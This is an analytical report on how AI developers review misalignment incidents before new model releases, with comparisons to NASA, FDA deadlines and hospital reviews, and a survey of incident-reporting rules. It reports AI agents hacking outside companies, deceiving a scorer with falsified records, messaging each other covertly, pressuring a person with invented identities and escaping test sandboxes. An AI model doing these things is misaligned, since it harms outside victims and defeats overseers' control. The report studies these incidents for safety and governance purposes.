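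The experiment does not fully explain the incident. The wider set contained more than the tasks staff had removed, and the scores come from simulations. Anthropic looked for a single root cause of the biased reasoning and found none. Milder forms appeared throughout RL. If training had been rewarding them, one would expect them to become more common as it went on, but they did not.

In a separate experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 flawed RL tasks of the kind it normally tries to remove, in which a model can score well by cheating instead of doing the work. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models tested ever did. The result shows that training on flawed tasks can lead a model to carry out such an attack, which gives both Anthropic and OpenAI a reason to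 look for these tasks before the next release. It can't show how much flawed tasks contributed to any real incident.

Anthropic named its own decision as a cause, which OpenAI had not yet done in its August report. Anthropic gives usability as the reason for the decision and mentions no deadline. Still, managers had to choose between a more popular model and a more cautious one on weak evidence, and developers face similar decisions before many launches.

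### The METR inquiry and the training delay

Anthropic was already talking to METR about an outside investigation when it disclosed the breaches, and it had signed an agreement by 9 September. The inquiry was to last eight weeks, with the option of an extension. METR may see records from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. These are much better terms than a few days on OpenAI's premises with a fixed list of questions.

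However, Anthropic did not delay its releases for the inquiry. It launched Opus 5.5 about two weeks after announcing the agreement, so METR's findings on the breaches are very unlikely to have affected that model.

A review of another incident was also still under way after two launches. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic published its analysis 80 days later, on 23 October. Associated Press reports that the model had invented identities to pressure a person to approve malware. Anthropic wrote in its analysis that Mythos 5 was "very difficult to shift" from the attack, even when the company told it that it was dealing with real people.

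On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had not taken this step after the July breaches. Amodei announced the delay as part of his argument for a slower pace across the industry. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

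The company had raised $81 billion in its initial public offering eleven days earlier, so it now had public shareholders who might object to the delay. Postponing training leaves more room to act on findings than postponing the release, because staff can still change what the model learns. But Anthropic alone decides whether its progress is satisfactory, and KTVU links the delay to general safety concerns, without naming an incident whose review must be finished first.

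KTVU also reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2025. If releases speed up as well, more reviews will still be open when the next model is ready.

### Meta and Google: the same test partner

Irregular also ran the tests behind the incidents at Meta and Google. Meta disclosed on 5 August that a misconfiguration had let one of its models reach the internet, where the model hacked another company. A spokesperson for Irregular told the Associated Press that this was the same issue Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

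One fault in a supplier's test environment had therefore affected at least two developers. Anthropic had stopped its tests on 23 July and told Irregular about the breaches on 27 July. From then on, Irregular was best placed to warn its other customers, and any developer that relied on it had a reason to search its own records before releasing another model.

Five days after its disclosure, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run on their own machines. A developer can change or withdraw a model it runs itself, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded. Reviewing an incident is therefore most useful before an open release, although the public reports don't show whether Muse Glimmer shared anything relevant with the model that had broken out.

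Meta delayed another Muse model before releasing it in September. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety and security concerns, but also implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. The delay suggests that Meta was willing to postpone a launch on safety grounds, but ETV Bharat didn't connect it to the August incident.

Google's case is the least documented. In May 2026 a Gemini model hacked three companies during a test of its cyber abilities. It guessed passwords at one company and found login details for the other two in a public repository. Google confirmed this on 18 September, about four months later, and only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

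Twelve days after that, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, with restricted access at first. Google may have had ample time for a thorough review if it discovered the hacks in May, but it had less than two weeks if it learned of them in September. Outsiders can't judge whether the time was sufficient without the date of discovery and some account of the causes, which is a good reason for developers to publish both.

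### Why OpenAI could review the GPT-4o update in a week

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday it was clear that the model had become far too eager to please, a fault researchers call sycophancy. That night staff changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday they began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May.

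The review could be this quick because the change was recent and reversible, and the cause had to lie within one update. OpenAI still had the earlier version and knew how it behaved, so it could remove the fault without knowing exactly which part of the update had caused it. Its explanation remained a hypothesis. One possible cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

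The review also covered OpenAI's decision to launch. Before the release, some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Other tests looked good, and users in a small trial had liked the new version, so OpenAI went ahead. It later called this the wrong decision. The tests it used to approve launches also hadn't included one specifically for sycophancy. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as a possible reason to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the numbers look good.

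Anthropic made a similar choice a year later, when it preferred the more usable version of Mythos 5 to the one that scored slightly better on alignment. In both cases the warning was weak and the evidence that people would like the model was strong. After an incident, a developer can easily write a rule that lets staff stop a launch over such a warning, but outsiders and staff alike can only learn from later launches whether anyone uses it.

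Simply going back to the previous week's version would have fixed few of the incidents of 2026. It would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from leaving each other messages, or closed the openings in the test environment.

### Why a day was too short for Grok

xAI's case looks as simple as OpenAI's at first. On 8 July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, including praise of Hitler. xAI removed posts and restricted the account, then launched its new model, Grok 4, late the next day. On 12 July it apologised and explained that an update to the code around the chatbot had been active for 16 hours. Old instructions in that code had told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people, so it had echoed extremist views. xAI said that the underlying model was not at fault.

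If that explanation is correct, a day was enough to remove the instructions, and no unrelated fault in the model was an obstacle to releasing Grok 4. But xAI published the explanation three days after the launch, so customers had to accept the new model without it.

The incident also affected Grok 4 through its web searches. On 15 July xAI acknowledged that when users asked the new model for its surname, it searched the internet, found coverage of the name Grok had given itself during the incident ("MechaHitler"), and repeated it. Removing the faulty instructions did not prevent this. xAI might have found the problem by spending a few minutes before the launch asking Grok 4 about the incident.

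xAI had also had a warning. After somebody changed Grok's instructions without permission in May, the company promised that employees would no longer be able to alter them without a review, and that a team would watch the chatbot's answers around the clock. Two months later, another change around the model caused a worse incident. Whatever xAI did to keep its promise, it did not stop a harmful change from staying live for most of a day.

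### When no launch was at stake

Two reports from November 2026 help separate the effect of an upcoming launch from other causes of a weak response. They concern Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Trajectory Labs, a small company that tests models. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) summarises both.

In October, Trajectory Labs gave AI agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch AI's live website for answers that did not exist. They probed it for hidden pages, tried to exploit its database and impersonated members of its staff. Trajectory Labs redirected them to a local copy of the site, but twice the agents worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's address and went back.

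The staff had no model to release, yet they too made a quick repair that left the cause in place. The agents still had an impossible task and an instruction never to stop, so they had the same reason to look for another route. OpenAI had made a similar mistake when it rebuilt its server in July. Release pressure can make such a mistake more likely, but removing the pressure does not always prevent it.

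The two organisations published their reports on 13 November, about two to six weeks after the incident, which is no faster than some developers who had a launch approaching. Having no launch may have helped them be candid more than it helped them be quick. Trajectory Labs described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch AI published its own account and proposed that testers get consent from the owners of any site they use, watch their agents during the test and report fully afterwards.

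Neely's other explanation for the candour is that each organisation knew the other would publish, so neither could leave out much. He concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. But his explanation also fits some of the larger cases. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and Google confirmed its incident when a newspaper already had the story. The companies that Claude broke into had not noticed the breaches, so Anthropic was under less outside pressure to disclose them than OpenAI or Google was.

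## What do other industries show about deadlines and learning from failure?

Evidence from spaceflight, drug regulation and hospitals suggests that a launch date can weaken a review even when nobody intends it to. It also suggests that organisations learn less from failures than they believe, and even less from near misses. A deadline for the review itself can help, but a team can meet it with weak fixes.

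NASA's response to a fault it found in October 2002 is the best-documented case and the one that most resembles an AI developer's position. NASA asked for an explanation of the fault, then launched twice before the explanation was due.

### The foam inquiry that NASA postponed

On 7 October 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis took off on mission STS-112. Half a minute later, a piece of insulating foam about a foot long broke off the fuel tank and dented the covering of a booster rocket. The mission otherwise went well. On 16 January 2003 foam from the same part of the tank hit the left wing of another shuttle, Columbia, during the launch of mission STS-107. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died.

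The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA handled foam that came off the tank during an Atlantis launch, before Columbia's last flight. The group that studied launch photographs recommended classifying the foam loss as an "In-Flight Anomaly", as NASA had done every other time it noticed foam coming off that part of the tank. This classification required a named part of the organisation to solve the problem, or prove that it did not endanger the shuttle or crew, before the next launch.

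Managers decided against it and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by 5 December. The next shuttle, STS-113, was due to launch on 10 November. The deadline later slipped until after Columbia's planned return, so NASA had scheduled two flights before it would know why the foam had come off.

The weaker classification also meant that managers didn't have to discuss the Atlantis foam before Columbia's launch, because NASA's rules required them to discuss open anomalies but not open actions. The documents from Columbia's pre-launch review don't mention the foam.

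NASA's earlier decisions show that the stronger classification had already lost much of its force.

| Flight | Foam lost from this part of the tank | What NASA decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STS-7, June 1983 | A piece 19 by 12 inches | Anomaly closed once staff had repaired the shuttle's tiles; the closing papers did not mention correcting the foam loss |
| STS-32R, January 1990 | Part of a gap up to 28 inches across | Anomaly closed on a theory about trapped gas; engineers made small vent holes |
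| STS-50, June 1992 | A piece 26 by 10 inches | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| STS-112, October 2002 | A piece 4 by 5 by 12 inches | No anomaly; an action due after the next launch |

Two more foam losses, in 1992 and 1994, went unnoticed until the Board had NASA look through its old pictures. In 1992 NASA also launched a shuttle while an anomaly about foam from another part of the tank was still open. Recording the Atlantis foam loss as an anomaly would have forced managers to discuss it, but they might well have closed the anomaly with another poor argument.

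They accepted a poor argument anyway. At the review for STS-113 on 31 October, the head of the tank project argued for flying on the grounds that foam had never seriously damaged a shuttle, that the design of this part of the tank had not changed, and that experienced workers had applied the foam. The claim about the design was false, and foam had come off Atlantis even though experienced workers had applied it. NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that no foam would come off the same area, but it left out three known losses and did not account for flights without usable pictures. The Board later counted seven losses in the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%.

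### Would waiting have helped?

NASA would probably not have found the cause of the foam loss by waiting until 5 December. Harwood's *External tank modifications more complex than expected* (2004) reports that engineers did not believe they understood the loss until February 2004, after months of testing. By then NASA had grounded the shuttles for a year. Preventing the loss was harder than expected, and NASA postponed the next flight from September 2004 to March 2005. In August 2004, NASA blamed poor application of the foam, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Blames Application of Foam for Shuttle Disaster* (2004). The investigators had left the cause of the foam loss open because nobody could recover the foam or the tank.

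When the shuttle finally flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank but missed the shuttle. NASA then grounded the shuttles for another year.

But NASA didn't need to know why the foam came off to see that its case for flying was poor. Somebody could have checked the claim about the design against the tank's records and counted the foam losses again from existing pictures, which would have been much quicker than working out the physics of foam. Similarly, an AI developer that can't explain an incident before a launch can still ask someone outside the launch team to check each statement in the argument for going ahead.

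The return to flight also showed that a list of conditions can narrow people's attention. The investigators had named 15 changes that NASA had to make before it flew again. A critique published by SpaceRef argues that NASA's leaders concentrated on those 15 and missed chances to deal with the organisational problems that outside reviewers kept finding. OpenAI's work after the Hugging Face breach was similarly uneven.

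### The space station deadline

NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. The station was late and over budget, and NASA's leaders feared losing the support of Congress and the White House. The date was realistic when NASA chose it in 2001, but delays used up the spare time until the agency needed ten launches in less than 16 months.

Every month the shuttle and station managers briefed the head of NASA, and more than half of their slides were usually about the days left before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters also sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. A long delay to STS-113 would have threatened that launch date. It would also have kept the station's crew in orbit beyond their 180-day limit, which was a legitimate reason to hurry.

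By December 2002, managers estimated that Node 2 would be one to two months late even with staff working through the holidays, but they kept the target. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, they were slowly accepting more risk to meet a schedule that they probably could not meet.

Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but staff in both programmes said there was, and the Board found the staff more convincing. The Board was more cautious about the foam, concluding that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled it. One employee had described this kind of influence, saying that "even though you don't want it to affect decision-making, it probably does".

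Linda Ham led the team that managed Columbia's flight and was also preparing the launch after it. She had attended the October review without questioning the case for flying. On 21 January, with Columbia in orbit, she wrote in an email that the "rationale was lousy then and still is". Most of her questions about the new foam strike concerned the next launch, which managers would again have to justify.

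The investigators had interviews, slides and emails, so they could show what people knew when they decided. Even so, they could only say that the deadline may have played a part. Outsiders have no comparable records for OpenAI's restart in July 2026, and their judgments in hindsight about an AI launch deserve at least as much caution.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

To find out how often deadlines do harm, researchers need to study many similar decisions, some made close to a deadline, rather than a single accident. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, has made hundreds of such decisions.

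In the 1990s the FDA began working to deadlines in return for fees from drug companies. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law forces the FDA to meet these deadlines, so they resemble a company's own launch date more than a legal deadline.

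*Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a review deadline with drugs approved at other times. After the deadlines took effect, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Drugs approved in those weeks were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive the FDA's most serious warning. The original paper estimated that their odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times those of other drugs, but the margin of error ran from 1.3 to 27.8 because very few drugs are ever withdrawn.

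The FDA objected that the data contained errors. Carpenter and colleagues published corrected figures and stood by their conclusion, so the original numbers are an unreliable estimate of the size of the effect. In 2012, Carpenter and other co-authors published another analysis that again linked approvals just before a deadline to more safety problems. It suggested that the deadlines had cut short the last stage of discussion.

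A more serious difficulty is that reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the last week. Approvals of riskier drugs would then cluster just before the deadline, even if the deadline didn't affect anyone's judgement.

A newer study makes it less likely that this explanation is complete. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that approvals in several countries rise in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times were linked to more harmful side effects. Officials may well want to finish pending work before a holiday, but there is no obvious reason why doubtful drugs would be ready just then.

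FDA reviewers don't profit when a drug goes on sale. If a deadline can still affect their judgement, it could affect the judgement of an AI developer's managers more, because the managers are deciding about their own product. This is an inference from a different kind of decision. Drug reviewers work from completed trials, but after an AI incident, the people deciding on a launch may still be waiting for basic facts, as OpenAI's were in July.

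The drug studies also measure only the harm. Faster approval gets useful drugs to patients sooner, and a developer could make the same argument for releasing a model that helps defend computer networks.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

A developer that has had a serious incident may become safer because of it, whatever the state of its review. The best-known support for this idea is a 2010 study of rocket launches by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, which strategy+business summarises in *Making the Most of Failure*.

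Madsen and Desai examined more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail later than those that had not. They estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. These percentages come from a statistical model of how quickly the effect of an old launch on later results faded, not from tests of what engineers remembered.

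The study may have found learning where there was none. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, list it among several that rely on a similar calculation. In simplified form, it is:

chance of failure = a + b₁ × (number of earlier successes) + b₂ × (number of earlier failures)

If b₂ is negative, each past failure seems to make the next one less likely, which looks like learning. To test the method, Bennett and Snyder simulated 1,000 attempts, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of what had happened before. In one such series, the calculation still gave a statistically significant b₂ of about −0.03, as if every failure had cut the risk of another by three percentage points.

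The error comes from dividing a series of attempts at each failure. The attempts after the second failure, up to and including the third, must be a run of successes that ends in a failure. The same is true of every other run, except perhaps the last. Failures therefore always appear after successes have built up, so the calculation makes risk seem to grow with each success and drop after each failure.

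A second problem is that the usual significance test, which should give a false positive about 5% of the time, gave one nearly half the time with running totals like these.

Bennett and Snyder did not redo the rocket study, and they accept that its extra variables may have reduced the error. They used a safer method to study liver transplants, looking at how the result of one operation affected the next few. They found no direct evidence that surgical teams learned from failure. In some versions of the analysis, one failure made another slightly more likely.

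Their criticism has gained support. The judges who awarded it a prize called the flaw fundamental and the method widely used (Academy of Management, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, 2026). The launch industry's record is also unimpressive. More than 5% of orbital launches still fail, and the rate has not improved significantly in fifty years (Todd, Feast and colleagues, *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures*, 2024). New companies and new rockets could hide some learning by older companies, but if the industry learned a lot from failure, the rate would probably have fallen more.

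AI developers also work in conditions that make learning from failure harder. Schulze, Barlow and Angus, in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, accept that organisations learn from failure when causes are fairly clear and failures are rare. They consider it uncertain whether this holds for innovative work, where experiments often fail and nobody is sure why. Training a frontier model is closer to innovative work of this kind. A developer therefore has to show what it changed after an incident and whether the change worked, because the incident alone isn't evidence that the developer has become more careful.

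### Why near misses teach even less

NASA did little when foam fell from the shuttle Atlantis, but after the loss of Columbia it carried out a huge investigation that led to 29 recommendations. Desai compares the two events in the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). He says NASA could have learned much of the same from the Atlantis foam, but did little about it because it counted that flight as a success.

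Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley argue in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008) that people judge near misses as successes and so feel safer after them. In one experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive it in bad weather. Everyone saw the same figures for the risk of failure, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses (Dillon and Tinsley supplement). That group was more willing to drive on.

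The extra paragraph changed how dangerous the situation felt but not the stated odds. Some extra confidence can be reasonable after a machine survives repeated danger, since a rover that has come through several storms may be tougher than the figures suggest. That reasoning is much weaker when chance explains the escape. The foam from Atlantis happened to hit a booster and not a wing, and that did not make the next piece any less dangerous.

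How people think about a near miss also affects the risks they take afterward. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied decisions about hurricanes and about an oil rig in the path of a storm. People took more risks when they thought of an earlier escape as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they thought of it as a disaster that almost happened. A review team can apply this by writing down what would have followed if one lucky detail had been different.

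The participants made hypothetical choices, usually alone and in a few minutes. People at a company have colleagues, procedures and records that might correct the mistake, though these didn't correct it at NASA.

AI developers have a big advantage over NASA because they can repeat a near miss. NASA could not launch Atlantis again and again to see where the foam went. Anthropic did rerun its near miss, and found that its research model had probably stopped its attack by luck. If a developer has time for only one experiment before a launch, rerunning the near miss that seems to have depended most on luck would be a reasonable choice.

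### Do reviews improve anything?

If organisations don't reliably learn from failure on their own, a structured review might help them do so. There is good evidence that short reviews within a team help, but much weaker evidence for investigations meant to prevent rare accidents.

*Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants. In a debrief, people who have just finished a task discuss what happened and what to do differently. On average, those who held debriefs performed about 25% better than those who did not. The benefit was similar for teams and individuals, and in simulations and at work. A larger analysis by Keiser and Arthur (2021) also found a substantial benefit.

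Most of these debriefs are short, and the participants soon do a similar task again, so they can test what they learned. Debriefs like these suit some of the work after an AI incident. For example, responders who have just shut down a group of agents could discuss the alert the same afternoon and handle the next one better. But nobody in these studies was looking for a hidden cause, so the studies provide little evidence about whether a month's search through training data will prevent another breach.

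Hospitals offer a closer comparison. After a patient suffers serious harm, many carry out a root cause analysis. A small team interviews staff, reconstructs events and recommends changes. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 302 of these analyses, covering eight years at one US academic medical centre. Teams proposed 731 solutions across 106 of the cases. The most common was training (20%), followed by process changes (about 20%) and reminders of existing policy (15%). The same kinds of event kept happening, even after repeated analyses.

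Safety specialists consider training and reminders weak because they depend on people remembering to act differently. Stronger actions change the equipment or the surroundings, such as using a connector that can't fit the wrong tube. By that standard, Anthropic's decision to cut live internet access from its internal evaluations was a strong action. Its request that test partners tell models not to go online was weaker, because it works only if the partner gives the instruction and the model follows it.

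The hospital study covered only one institution and had no comparison group, so there might have been more accidents without the reviews. Some events would also recur in a large hospital however good its reviews were. But later work is consistent with the study's findings. Martin-Delgado and colleagues concluded in a 2020 review of the research that root cause analysis is useful for finding causes but not for putting effective preventive measures in place.

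An AI developer is probably more likely to choose weak actions as a launch approaches. A team can write a new rule or hold a training session within a week, while rebuilding a test environment or retraining a model may take months. Someone who has to complete the list of actions before launch day will be tempted to choose ones that can be finished in time. But the hospital teams chose weak actions very often even though they had no product launch to meet.

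### When a deadline helps a review

US hospitals also have a deadline for the review itself. The Joint Commission, which accredits most of them, expects a hospital to complete its analysis and a plan of action within 45 business days of learning of a serious event.

There is a good case for such a limit. Staff move to other jobs or return to urgent work, and a review with no end date is easy to put off. NASA managers, for example, could move the due date of the foam inquiry past Columbia's flight without having to change anything else. A review team can also cite a fixed date when a manager wants its engineers for another project.

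The Joint Commission's 45-day limit doesn't ensure a good review. Kellogg and colleagues read analyses from a US hospital, where the limit would normally apply, and found many weak actions. A team that is short of time can meet the deadline by stopping at the first plausible cause. The Joint Commission asks for a plan within the 45 days, which is more sensible than asking for proof that every change works, because some changes take longer than that to make and test.

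NASA treated the launch date as fixed and let the inquiry slip. The Joint Commission instead gives hospitals 45 days to finish the inquiry, but they keep treating patients in the meantime, so the same failure could happen again before the inquiry ends. Software teams sometimes go further and freeze new releases until they have dealt with a problem.

Under the hospital rule, a review that began on 20 July 2026, when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, would have been due on 22 September, nearly three weeks after the release of GPT-6 Astra. The rule would have given OpenAI a deadline for reviewing its staff's decisions, but it would not have delayed Astra unless the company had also agreed to wait for the review.

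## Do laws or company rules require a finished review before the next release?

No law in the EU, California or New York requires a developer to finish reviewing an incident before releasing its next model, and neither do OpenAI's published rules. OpenAI comes closest, because by November 2026 it required a safety review before a model could move to its next stage. It describes this review as a check of the model and its safeguards, which staff could complete even if an earlier incident was still unexplained.

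A developer may have a duty to report an incident, to investigate it, or to hold a release until the investigation is done. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at the US standards agency, uses "reporting" to mean a formal notice to a government body. These duties are separate, so a developer can send that notice on time while knowing almost nothing about the cause, and a thorough investigation doesn't by itself prevent it from releasing another model the same week.

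| Rule | Report | Investigate | Hold a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | Yes, without delay | No |
| EU code of practice (most capable general-purpose models) | First report within 2 to 15 days, final report within 60 days of resolution | Yes, including root causes | Only if the developer judges the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | No separate duty | No, but developers must follow their own published frameworks |
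| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Within 72 hours | No separate duty | No |
| White House task force's demand | Immediately | Developers must quickly remedy any harm | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | To affected parties and the government | Yes, with a report afterwards | Leaders must accept the risk; containment must work before agents restart |
| OpenAI's disclosure targets | To the public within 6 or 12 business days; no limit for large cases | Depends on the case | No |
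| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | No deadline | Yes | No, they cover training runs |
| OpenAI's stage reviews | No deadline | No separate duty | Yes, until a safety review of the model and safeguards |

### Europe: an explanation, but possibly after the launch

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act gives a provider two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents, as Sidhu and colleagues set out. The provider must then investigate without delay and take corrective action. It must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. A developer wanting to retrain a model straight after an incident would therefore have to notify the authorities first.

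Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds dates in its safety chapter:

- a first report within two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm
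- an update at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved
- a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

A developer that has signed the code must also eventually explain the root causes of a serious incident, including which safeguards failed or were bypassed. But suppose these deadlines had applied to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI had counted the incident as resolved on 20 July, when it blocked the test. Its final report would have been due on 18 September, 15 days after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI had counted the incident as resolved later, the report would have been due even later.

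OpenAI notified EU authorities about the breach, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance. GovAI points out that the EU rules did not require an outside investigation, and that developers don't have to routinely share what they learn with one another.

### Why the breach fell below California's threshold

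California officials concluded that the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, GovAI writes. SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, requires reports only of a "critical safety incident", which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. It can take four forms:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and a person is killed or injured
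- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and a person is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody was hurt in July, so only the last form could plausibly have applied. The agents did falsify records to deceive a scorer, and ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception. But somebody would also have had to show that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with SB 53, and the risks that count under it include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Few of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 came close to that scale.

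New York's RAISE Act will probably miss similar events. The final version replaced an earlier threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, with California's definition. New York's 72-hour deadline is shorter than California's, but it will help only with incidents that meet that definition.

Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a fine. If a company promised in its framework to finish reviewing serious incidents before its next launch, California could enforce that promise.

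OpenAI made no such promise in the framework it published on 28 May 2026, about six weeks before the breach. It commits to finding an incident's root cause, scope and impact, and afterwards to working on longer-term solutions. The step most like a post-incident review is optional, since OpenAI "may also conduct a retrospective if needed" to record lessons and deal with unfinished actions.

The framework does bar OpenAI from deploying a model if the remaining risk is too high. Staff can use investigations of serious incidents as part of the evidence for estimating that risk, so an unexplained incident could stop a launch if they took it seriously enough. They could also decide that the new model's safeguards make the missing explanation unimportant.

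### Federal guidance on restarting

In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI) declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer reports that days later the force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. He will have to decide when the duty to disclose begins. In the case of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, Anthropic took 72 days to discover what its model had done, so a rule that applied only from discovery would not have prevented most of the delay.

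On 16 October, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. The practices mainly address cases where an agent takes significant actions without instruction and breaks its operator's limits or weakens human oversight. Unlike California's law, they cover these cases even when no outsider is harmed. They also cover near misses.

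The most relevant practice for a developer in a hurry concerns recovery. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists what the agencies want an organisation to do before its agents resume work:

- rebuild from versions of the model and software that it has verified
- patch or report the flaws the agents exploited
- check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work
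- test whether the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agents did
- record the decision to restart and the risk that leaders have accepted
- prepare a report on the incident.

OpenAI's restart on 7 July met only some of the items on this list. If responders had replayed the earlier episodes with agents that were stuck on impossible tasks, they might have seen the agents again look for a way to contact one another.

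The agencies also advise organisations to preserve evidence, including model weights, intermediate versions and the actions that a system blocked. People should verify the main facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not meet the cross-checking standard in August, because the model that read most of their transcripts had taken part in the attack. For training, the agencies advise developers to avoid recovering in a way that reinforces the bad behaviour or makes it harder to detect next time. Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought carries that risk.

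The guidance is looser on releases. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that organisations should start or resume training, tests or deployments only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. This makes leaders clearly responsible, but they may also be the people who want the launch. The checks before a restart also focus on containment, and a team can confirm that a barrier holds without knowing why its agents tried to get past it.

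In the TechRadar opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the practices are written for the companies whose agents escape and give little help to the organisations those agents attack. He also criticises the definition for leaving out agents that follow an attacker's hidden instructions. His company sells services to potential victims, but the gap is real. A developer could recover well internally and still notify an affected government 84 days after a breach, as OpenAI did with Australia. The practices ask developers to notify affected parties but don't set a number of days.

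Even without becoming law, the guidance is expected to become a benchmark for whether a developer acted reasonably, according to the National Law Review article, so a company that restarted agents without these checks might have to justify that in court. NIST also plans to revise its main guide to incident response, and MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that it may add a part on AI systems that malfunction or act in unintended ways. The current guide mostly covers defending a system against attackers, but in most of the 2026 cases the AI system itself carried out the attack.

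### OpenAI's deadlines for telling the public

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, where misalignment means a model behaving in ways its developer did not intend. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide how much investigation it needs. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relies on Axios, OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations can take longer, especially if they involve outsiders, so a case like the Hugging Face breach would have no fixed deadline.

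OpenAI deliberately separates disclosure from review. It intends to publish incidents even before it has investigated them, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, and even if it hasn't fully corrected the behaviour, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. This is a good way to avoid the mistake Anthropic made in July, when it published an explanation of its models' motives that it later had to withdraw. It also means that a prompt disclosure isn't a sign that OpenAI has finished its review.

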